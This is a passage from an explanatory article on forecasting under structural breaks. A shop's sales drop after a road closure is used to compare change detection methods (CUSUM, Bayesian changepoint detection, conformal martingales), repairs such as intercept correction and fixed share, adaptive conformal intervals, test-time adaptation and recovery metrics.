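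These delays apply only if the shop knows what change to look for. If the scores are designed to detect a fall of 30, a fall of 15 gives an average score of zero, so the total doesn't tend to rise. If the shop's coefficient drops from 0.8 to 0.2 but the mean stays the same, the errors still average zero and the average score remains −2.

An outlier can also trigger a false alarm. The day after a coach party, the forecast is 48 too high, which scores +30 and sets off the alarm at once. Capping the daily score at, say, 4 would prevent this, because it would then take at least two high-scoring readings to set off the alarm.

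### Estimating the time since the last break

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, describe a method that doesn't need to know the size of the change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length, the time since the last break. After each reading, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each run length, it calculates how probable the new reading is, using only the data from that run.
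2. It multiplies each run length's weight by this probability.
3. It moves a share 1/λ of all the weight to a run length of zero, in case a break has just occurred. The remaining runs grow by one.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1 and averages the forecasts from all run lengths.

λ is the average time the user expects between breaks. If a break seems likely, the short runs get most of the weight, and the forecast stops using data from before the break. The forecast interval also widens, because few readings are left to estimate the new level.

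Suppose the shop applies this method to its forecast errors with λ at 1,000 days and assumes that a break would shift the average error by an unknown amount, typically about 6. If every error after the closure is exactly −6, the probability of a recent break is about 10% after three readings, 40% after four and 80% after five. Not knowing the size of the shift therefore delays detection by about a day.

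A smaller λ makes the method more sensitive, as *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) points out. With λ at 100 days, the probability would pass one half after three readings, but the shop would also react more often to harmless dips. Most shops have seen too few lasting breaks to estimate λ well.

Adams and MacKay tested the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, three years of stock returns and more than a century of coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated breaks closely matched the visible jumps. On the other charts, Adams and MacKay marked political events and a mining law, but they didn't count false alarms or measure delays, so these examples provide little evidence of how reliable the alarms would be.

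Neural networks can learn to do something similar without anyone programming it. *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on sequences of 30 examples in which one linear rule replaced another partway through. When the rule changed, the error of networks given no warning rose to almost ten times that of a network told when the change would happen. A network told one step after the change recovered immediately, while those given no warning needed several more examples.

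The networks without the exact date performed almost as well as a Bayesian method that averages over all possible dates and is optimal for this task. Most of their delay therefore came from a lack of evidence, which a better network couldn't have supplied. These networks were also less accurate before the change than the one given the exact date, because their predictions had to allow for a break.

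### Betting against an unchanged world

Both methods need a model of the readings. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) notes that CUSUM in particular makes very strong assumptions about the data before and after the change. Conformal martingales assume only that, as long as nothing has changed, the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

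The method ranks each new reading among all readings so far and turns the rank into a number p between 0 and 1. If the new reading is lower than 98% of the readings, p is about 0.02. While nothing changes, every value of p is equally likely. After the readings fall, low values of p become more common.

To collect this evidence, the program makes an imaginary bet each day that p will be low. It starts with a capital of 1 and could, for example, multiply it by 0.5/√p each day. A p of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a p of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p of 1 halves it. The bet is fair because the factor averages 1 when all values of p are equally likely. If the pattern never breaks, the capital therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and setting off an alarm placed there, however long the program runs.

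However, a fair bet still loses money on a typical day. With this rule, sixty ordinary days would usually reduce the capital to about one hundred-thousandth of its starting value, and the program would have to win back the loss after the closure before it could raise the alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that such losses can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the length of the normal period.

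One solution is to start a new bet every day and combine the results, so that some bets have not yet lost anything when the change comes. The detection delay then grows only logarithmically with the length of the normal period before the change. In a simulation with a shift of 1.2 standard deviations, the new method was about 350 times faster than the old one when the change came at the latest point tested.

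If the user instead accepts occasional false alarms, a version of their method eventually matches the formula for CUSUM, even when neither distribution is known in advance. This result describes a limit in which the change comes after a long normal period, and the proof assumes independent readings. With only sixty days of records, the shop could expect a longer delay than the formula gives.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends these martingales for detecting changes in a process, and ordinary conformal tests for finding individual odd readings. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a conformal test for individual readings from industrial sensors, developed at IBM. The test compares a pretrained model's latest forecast error with its earlier errors, giving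 more weight to those from similar conditions. It produces a p-value that operators can read as a false-alarm rate. If they set the alarm at 1%, about 1% of normal readings should trigger it.

A threshold of 1% requires at least 99 past errors at full weight, so the shop's sixty days would not be enough. The false-alarm guarantee also weakens when past errors differ from present ones, so the method adjusts its weights to keep false alarms down after conditions change. But if the weights move to errors from after the closure, the alarms will stop while the road is still closed. An operator who wants to know about lasting changes therefore needs a second test that keeps the old baseline.

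### Can one detector recognise anything unfamiliar?

A general detector would flag any out-of-distribution input after seeing only normal examples. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when an algorithm can learn to do this, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible as it sees more normal examples.

Researchers have proved that no algorithm can learn from normal inputs alone to detect abnormal ones for all distributions. One obstacle is overlap between normal and abnormal inputs. For example, the best cut-off between ordinary forecast errors and those after the closure is −3, and it still misclassifies 16% of each. A detector trained only on normal days has no data for finding this cut-off, and a different surprise would require a different one.

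Learning can be impossible even when normal and abnormal inputs don't overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthened this result by proving that it holds even if the algorithm may use as many examples as each case needs. Any finite set of normal examples leaves gaps, and the detector can't distinguish gaps that contain unseen normal inputs from gaps that contain abnormal ones.

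Extra assumptions make the problem solvable. If abnormal inputs are always more than 10 away from every normal one, a detector can accept any input within 10 of a past normal example and reject the rest. It never accepts an abnormal input, and it rejects fewer normal ones as examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that such a minimum distance is enough, and so is a limit on how abruptly the probability density can change, provided the two kinds of input don't overlap. They suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks often have these properties.

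In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of their paper, Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their theory concerns single inputs, so it doesn't contradict the results for CUSUM. A system that can't reliably classify a single reading can still detect a lasting change, because the evidence from many readings adds up.

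### Are anomalies harder to forecast?

Zhu, Carpentier and Verbeke (2026), in *When Foundation Models Are One-Liners*, tested whether pretrained forecasting models can detect anomalies. A model that has learned what normal series look like should make larger forecast errors on abnormal ones. But none of the five model families they tested, including Chronos and TimesFM, detected anomalies significantly better than two one-line formulas, the variance in a moving window and the squared difference between readings. They conclude that anomalies are not consistently harder to forecast or reconstruct than normal data.

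A system that relies on forecast errors to detect a break can miss one that makes the data easy to predict. If a broken till records sales of exactly 100 every day, the shop's forecasts are perfect and the errors raise no alarm. *Complexity- and Statistics-Guided Anomaly Detection in Time Series Foundation Models* describes a related problem, in which pretrained models reconstruct abnormal data about as accurately as normal data, often when the series has strong slow movements.

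A forecaster that adapts quickly makes smaller errors after a lasting change, which makes the change harder to detect. The shop's rigid model is 6 too high every day after the closure, so its errors keep adding to the CUSUM total. If the shop instead forecast that tomorrow's sales would equal today's, the average error would shrink from 6 on day 61 to less than 1 by day 70. One solution is to keep an old model running only to monitor its errors.

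Other studies are more favourable to pretrained models. Park and Yoon report in *A Comparative Study of Adaptation Strategies for Time Series Foundation Models* that these models beat methods trained for a specific task. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Oil and Gas Drilling* found that Chronos-2 scored best on two signals that can warn of a stuck drill pipe, although its advantage depended on the signal. These results can be consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues, because a model can beat more complicated methods and still be no better than a moving variance.

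Lan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Anlu*, compared 16 methods on 532 series from ten datasets. On their main measure, the average rank was 7.9 for Chronos, 8.5 for the moving variance and 8.7 for TimesFM. Results varied widely between datasets. On Yahoo's data, TimesFM scored 90 out of 100 and the moving variance 28, but on NAB, TimesFM scored 22 and the moving variance 47. TimeRCD, a pretrained model built for anomaly detection, had an average rank of 2.4, so the weakness of Chronos and TimesFM seems to come from using forecast errors as the signal, not from pretraining itself.

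Lan and colleagues' own model came first, with an average rank of 1.3. It takes a second input, a record of normal operation, because the same pattern can be a fault under some conditions and routine under others. For example, a missing pulse is a fault in a machine that must produce one every cycle, but not in a machine that may skip some.

They trained the model to use this record by giving it pairs of examples with the same series but different reference records and different correct labels. A model that ignored the reference could not get both right. On a benchmark of 350 series, the reference raised the average score from 0.542 to 0.607. Replacing the reference with zeros lowered the score to 0.499.

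The reference gives the detector information that the series may not contain, but somebody has to choose the reference. If it were a record from before day 61, the shop's sales of 70 would look like a fault for as long as the road stayed closed. Those sales would look normal against a record from during the closure, but the detector might then raise an alarm when the road reopened.

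## How can a predictor limit the damage and recover?

A shop that doesn't know about the road closure will forecast about 6 too high on day 61, whichever sensible method it uses. The methods differ in how quickly that error shrinks and in how well they forecast on ordinary days. Some need only the latest sales figures, while others need a set of alternative models or advance notice that the road will close.

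### Forgetting the old mean

The simplest repair is the no-change forecast, in which the shop drops the long-run mean and uses today's sales as tomorrow's forecast. After the closure, this forecast's average error shrinks by a fifth each day, but on ordinary days its typical error is about 5% larger than the formula's.

Intercept correction keeps the shop's formula and adds its latest error to the next forecast. If the formula was 6 too high today, the shop lowers tomorrow's forecast by 6. Writing this out gives

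corrected forecast = today's sales + 0.8 × (today's sales − yesterday's sales)

The outdated 100 has cancelled out. The shop would get the same formula by differencing, which here means applying the model to daily changes in sales instead of their level. The formula keeps the coefficient of 0.8, which is still correct after the closure.

A single error is noisy, so the shop could instead add the average of its last five errors to its forecast. This works like a short data window. A longer window averages out more noise, but old errors take longer to drop out of it.

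| Method | Typical error, ordinary days | Too high on day 61 | Day 62 | Day 65 | Day 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 3.0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| No-change forecast | 3.16 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Correction by the last error | 4.24 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correction by the last five errors | 3.29 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0 |

Correcting each forecast by the last error removes the bias after one day but raises the typical error on ordinary days by 41%. It is also risky at long horizons. If the shop adds the correction at every step of a rollout, a correction of −6 lowers the far-ahead forecast from 100 to 70, which is correct after the closure, but an ordinary error of 3 also shifts the forecast by 15.

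In *Robust approaches to forecasting*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015) derive the bias and variance of such repairs for several problems, including measurement errors and unexpected shifts in the mean. The repairs reduce the typical error when the shift is large compared with the noise. For the shop, correcting by the last error improves one-step forecasts only if the long-run mean has moved by more than 15.

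In their British forecasts for the 2008 recession, the three economists found that intercept correction and differencing both prevented significant forecast failure but made prediction intervals much wider. The repaired models also tended to do better than cruder methods that ignored the models' coefficients.

Their work also shows that correcting forecasts can make them worse. British unemployment had no obvious location shift after 2008, and in 2010 the corrected forecasts had larger errors than the uncorrected ones. Intercept correction can also exaggerate a break if the series switches between regimes and the model already allows for the switch back.

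A faulty reading calls for the opposite adjustment to a real break. Suppose the till shows 94 after a day of 100. If sales really fell because of the closure, the best forecast for the next day is 89.2, which is what intercept correction gives. If the till missed six sales, the best forecast is 100, so the old formula would be 4.8 too low and the corrected one 10.8 too low. The shop can't tell from one reading whether sales fell or the till missed some. A coach party distorts the forecast even more. After a single day of 160, the corrected forecast is 208.

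### Hedging between forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't know whether a break will come can pool several forecasts. An equal mix of the old formula and the no-change forecast has a typical error of 3.04 on ordinary days. But after the closure, the old formula still has half the weight, so the mix settles at 3 too high. Pooling works best when a shift pushes the models in different directions. In the British output forecasts, the pooled forecast never ranked first or second.

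A forecaster can also adjust each predictor's weight as results come in. The usual method multiplies the weight by a factor that shrinks as the predictor's latest loss grows, but after a long calm period, the predictors that did worse have almost no weight left. Suppose the owner has a second formula, based on a neighbouring shop's experience, with a long-run mean of 70. On ordinary days it forecasts 6 too low, so its weight relative to the first formula's falls by a factor of about 7.4 each day. After sixty such days, it would need sixty days of closure to catch up.

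Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth solved this with a method called fixed share. According to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013), they were the first to study the case in which the best predictor may change over time. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) gives the update, which has two steps:

1. Reduce each predictor's weight according to its latest loss, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
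2. Take a fraction α of each predictor's weight and divide it equally among the others.

The second step keeps every predictor available. With α at 0.01, the closure formula still has a weight of about 1.2% on the evening of day 60. If we leave out the noise, the forecasts then recover like this:

| Day | Weight of the closure formula | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 61 | 1.2% | 5.9 |
| 62 | 9% | 5.5 |
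| 63 | 42% | 3.5 |
| 64 | 83% | 1.0 |
| 65 | 96% | 0.2 |

On ordinary days, the second formula's small weight pulls the forecast down by only 0.07.

Fixed share comes with a guarantee about regret, which is how much its total loss exceeds that of the best sequence of predictors chosen in hindsight. With M predictors, T steps and k switches, *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) gives the bound for a well-chosen α as essentially

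regret ≤ (1/η) × [(k + 1) ln M + k ln(T/k)]

where η depends on the loss function and is 1 for log loss. With two formulas, one switch and 1,000 days, this comes to about 8.3. The old formula loses about 2 a day after the closure, so the guaranteed cost of not knowing when to switch is roughly four days of using the wrong formula. The bound grows only slowly with T, so a long calm period before the break does little harm.

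*Online Learning with Automata-based Expert Sequences* (2017) derives that the best α is about k/T, but nobody knows k, the number of switches, in advance. A forecaster can instead let α shrink as 1/t. This replaces ln(T/k) in the bound with ln T, which adds about 23 to the bound for ten switches.

The more serious limitation is that fixed share's guarantee is only relative to the best predictors on the list, so the forecasts can still be poor if none of them suits the new situation. The shop was lucky to have a formula with the right mean on its list. Adding the no-change forecast would give it a reasonable fallback for a fall of any size.

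### Widening the intervals after misses

Adaptive conformal inference leaves the forecast alone and adjusts the prediction interval. It bases the interval on the model's past errors. For a 90% interval, it finds the distance that 90% of past errors stayed within and extends the interval that far on each side of the forecast. After each outcome, it changes the percentage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the rule

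α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss)

Here α is the intended share of misses, α(t) is the share used to set today's interval, and γ is the step size. "Miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α at 0.1 and γ at 0.05, each hit raises α(t) by 0.005 and narrows the next interval slightly. Each miss lowers α(t) by 0.045 and widens the next interval much more, so nine hits offset one miss.

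Suppose the shop keeps its old formula and has a long record of errors from before the closure. If the first outcomes after the closure are all misses, the intervals change as follows:

| Misses in a row | α(t) | Interval | Chance that the outcome falls inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (day 61) | 0.100 | forecast ± 4.9 | 36% |
| 1 | 0.055 | forecast ± 5.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.010 | forecast ± 7.7 | 72% |
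| 3 | −0.035 | unlimited | 100% |

A negative α(t) produces an interval that contains every possible value. The shop would get a week of these useless intervals before α(t) climbed back to zero.

The rule does guarantee average coverage, whatever happens to the data. Because α(t) can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, the misses and hits must nearly balance. Gibbs and Candès show that over T days the share of misses differs from α by at most

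(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ) / (Tγ)

which is 19/T here if α(1) is 0.1. Over 1,000 days, the share of misses must therefore be between about 8% and 12%. Over 100 days it could still be as high as 29%.

This guarantee applies to the average across days, not to any particular day. The shop computes the interval for day 61 before it has seen any effect of the closure, so the interval has a 36% chance of containing the outcome. Later hits can offset a run of misses in the average, but they can't help anyone who relied on the intervals during the break. A program could even meet the guarantee by giving unlimited intervals on nine days out of ten and an empty interval on the tenth.

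A larger step size γ lets the predictor adapt faster but makes its intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. With the old formula, α(t) would have to stay near 0.001 to cover 90% of outcomes after the closure, and steps of 0.005 are too coarse for that. Gibbs and Candès used a γ of 0.005 in their experiments, which gives steadier intervals but weakens the guarantee to 181/T.

They tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. It kept coverage close to 90% throughout, while a version with a fixed α clearly failed on some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. However, they averaged coverage over 500 trading days. Ten misses in a row would lower that average by only about two percentage points, so the tests are little guide to how the method performs in the first days of a shock.

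*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes a successor that adapts to the size of the shift without needing that size as an input. It gives bounds over shorter periods, but these still limit only the average over each period.

Old errors can also slow the recovery. Suppose the shop corrects its mean to 70 on day 70. Its record still contains errors of about −6 from the previous nine days, which the new formula wouldn't have made, and these keep the intervals too wide. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2025) addresses this by recalculating all past errors with the current model whenever a new outcome arrives.

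To do this fairly, the method has to predict each past outcome as if it had been missing from the data. Refitting the model every time would take far too long, but models whose forecasts are weighted sums of past outcomes allow a shortcut. If an outcome has a weight of 0.2 in its own fitted value and the ordinary error is 2, the error without that outcome is 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.5. Jun and Ohn report intervals up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target. The shortcut doesn't extend to forecasting networks in general.

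### Adapting without retraining

A pretrained model can adapt to a change of rule through its input alone, as Dudley and colleagues showed with transformers trained on sequences in which the rule changed once. The transformers nearly matched the optimal Bayesian baseline, which fits a rule for every possible time of the change, weights each rule by how well its time explains the data, and averages the predictions.

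The error jumped at the change even for the network that was given the date in advance. That network stopped using the old rule in time, but it had no examples of the new one, so its error rose to roughly its level at the start of the sequence. Knowing when a break will happen therefore prevents the errors that come from using outdated data, but a predictor still makes errors while it learns the new rule. A second experiment, with sequences in which each state depended on the last, showed the same pattern.

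Data from before a change can still be useful. When the new rule was almost the exact opposite of the old one, the network that knew the date used the earlier examples to predict the new rule. The shop's old data also remains useful, because the closure changes the mean but not the coefficient or the noise.

Test-time adaptation uses recent data to make small changes to a few of a model's parameters while it is in use, and keeps the rest fixed. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Medeiros, Sharifi-Noghabi and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses one small module to adjust the forecaster's input and another to adjust its output. The main difficulty, according to *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), is following real changes without making unstable updates in response to noise, brief fluctuations or anomalies.

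The measured gains are mostly small. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three such methods on five forecasters. The paper's own method splits a series into waves of different frequencies and adjusts each one. On hourly data from an electricity transformer, it reduced the squared error by 0.2% to 4.6%. In one case with 15-minute data, the reduction was nearly 13%.

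They also compared two ways to use new values when they arrive, either adjusting an earlier forecast or feeding the values to the unchanged model to make a new one. The new forecast was often at least as good for the same future period. Some of the improvement that seems to come from adaptation may therefore come from more recent input.

Waiting for outcomes also delays updates. Wang and colleagues update the modules only after every forecast in a batch has reached its last step, to avoid training on values that overlap with the forecasts under test. With 96-step forecasts and their most common batch size, that takes 192 steps, or eight days of hourly data. A method with this delay can follow a slow drift but can't help in the first week after a sudden break.

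Other methods avoid the delay by adapting without using the outcomes. In *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026) adjusted the parameters that rescale a network's internal values. When the network forecasts a number, the program rewards outputs that stay the same when the input changes slightly. When the network chooses between "up" and "down", the program also rewards confidence. This training signal can't detect when outputs are consistent and confident but wrong.

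The method reduced errors when the mean and spread of the artificial test data drifted gradually. When the repeating pattern switched abruptly, the errors stayed large even after the network updated its internal averages. Adaptation can also make predictions worse, as the tests on financial markets show. Without adaptation, the network predicted the daily direction of QQQ, an American share fund, correctly 50.3% of the time. Adjusting the parameters lowered this to 46.3%, while updating only the internal averages raised it to 52.5%. For the euro–dollar exchange rate, the paper reports a significant gain from updating the averages, but the sign of the test statistic implies a loss under the paper's own convention.

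### Telling the model about the cause

If the council announces the closure a week ahead, the owner can adjust the forecast before day 61. The owner then knows the date but not the effect on sales. If the owner guesses that the long-run mean will fall to 80, the forecast for day 61 is 2 too high instead of 6, and the far-ahead forecast is 10 too high instead of 30. If the council cancels the closure and the owner doesn't hear about it, the one-step forecasts will be 4 too low.

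Many series have known influences, such as promotions, prices, holidays and the weather. *The Arrow of Time* points out that ignoring these influences can be especially harmful when they cause spikes or changes of regime, and that most pretrained forecasting models still use only the history of the series.

Dudley and colleagues tested whether knowing when a government policy changed helps a model predict what follows, using records of infectious diseases in Thailand from 1980 to 2021. Each case covered 30 time steps around a policy change. They gave a pretrained model the other cases as examples, and in some versions also told it how far in time each observation was from the policy change. Every version received the expected direction of the effect, up or down, so the comparison measured the value of knowing the timing.

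The date reduced the average error by about 25% for the forecasts that the change affected most. These were made shortly before the change and, because each reached three steps ahead, extended past it. The advantage gradually disappeared once the model had data from after the change. This fits the artificial experiments, in which the networks could eventually detect the change on their own.

A similar test used the interest-rate announcements of the US Federal Reserve, whose dates are known well in advance. The model predicted the next day's federal funds rate and S&P 500 share index level, although the paper describes this as volatility forecasting. For both series, the error was lowest when the model received the number of business days to or from the nearest announcement. These dates don't reveal what the Federal Reserve will decide, so again the model learned only when to expect a change.

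News reports contain information about causes that have no regular schedule. Dai and colleagues propose a forecasting system with three parts. The first reads outside information and turns it into a signal, the second uses the signal to decide whether to switch predictors, and the third makes the forecast. A language model could help interpret the news, but Dai and colleagues don't want it to produce the forecast numbers.

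They argue that this design can achieve a lower error than the minimum possible for forecasts based only on history. This works only if somebody reports the cause in time and the system judges its effect correctly. A report on the evening of day 61 is too late for that day's forecast, but it could still save the shop several days of waiting for statistical evidence.

Forecasters can also try to model a break while it unfolds. They have to assume the shape of the change, such as a sudden step or an S-shaped curve, and estimate its size from a few readings. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry found that after a location shift, modelling the break worked little better than the simple repairs.

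### Handing over the decision

A system can decline to act on its forecast and pass the decision to a person or another model. Suppose a wrong order costs a shop £100 and asking the owner costs £5. If the owner always gets the order right, the shop should ask whenever the chance of a wrong order is above 5%.

This rule needs an accurate probability, which the model doesn't have after a break. On the evening of day 60, the old formula gives a 5% chance that the next day's sales will fall outside its 95% interval, but the real chance is 52%. A system that hands over only when its own model is uncertain would therefore carry on as usual. A separate alarm based on accumulated forecast errors would make it hand over, but in the case of the closure, the alarm takes more than three days on average to go off.

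The receiver also needs enough time and capacity. If each shop in a chain of 500 has one false alarm per 1,000 days, head office gets a false alarm every two days, which one person can handle. But a flood that closes roads across the region could trigger hundreds of alarms in the same week. Waymo's remote workers faced a similar surge in the San Francisco blackout. A human backup also helps little if the person isn't watching, as in the Tempe crash.

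An automatic fallback avoids these limits, but it needs a second method that still works after the same break. A weather service can fall back on a physics-based model, and the shop could use the no-change forecast.

Wu and colleagues apply the idea to adaptation. On days when a measure of uncertainty is higher than it was for 80% of the validation data, their program updates the network's internal averages but skips the riskier parameter changes. They report that this prevents many harmful updates. However, uncertainty may also be high just after a real break, so the rule may block parameter changes when they are most needed.

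### Measuring the recovery

Standard benchmarks average errors over long test periods, so they can hide a slow recovery. Dai and colleagues therefore want time-to-recovery to become the main measure of how well a forecaster adapts. They define it as the smallest number of steps k after a break for which

error at step k ≤ average error before the break

This definition of time-to-recovery is too easy to satisfy if read literally. The old formula never adapts to the closure, but noise brings its error below the old average on about 11% of days, so it would count as recovered after about nine days on average. A better definition would average the errors over many similar breaks or require the error to stay low for some time.

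Jun and Ohn instead define recovery by coverage, as the number of steps until the intervals again contain the intended share of outcomes. The two measures can give different results, because with wide enough intervals the shop could restore its coverage while its forecasts were still 6 too high.

Time-to-recovery also leaves out the error a method adds when nothing changes. The next table compares the shop's three simple repairs over a year with one closure. In the table, a method has recovered when its typical error, averaged over many such breaks, is within 5% of its level before the break. The last column gives the total squared error beyond the unavoidable noise.

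| Method | Days to recover after day 61 | Extra squared error in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correction by the last error | 1 | 3,321 |
| Correction by the last five errors | 5 | 736 |
| No-change forecast | 8 | 465 |

The method that recovers fastest has by far the largest total error, because it reacts to noise every day. Correcting by the last five errors would beat the no-change forecast only if breaks this large came more often than about once every 26 days.

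The old formula adds no error on ordinary days, but it adds 36 for each day of the closure, so after 13 days its total exceeds the no-change forecast's total for a year. The shop could use the old formula until an alarm sounds, then switch to the no-change forecast. One closure would then add roughly 140 to the error, plus about 1 a day until the shop had enough data to estimate the new mean.
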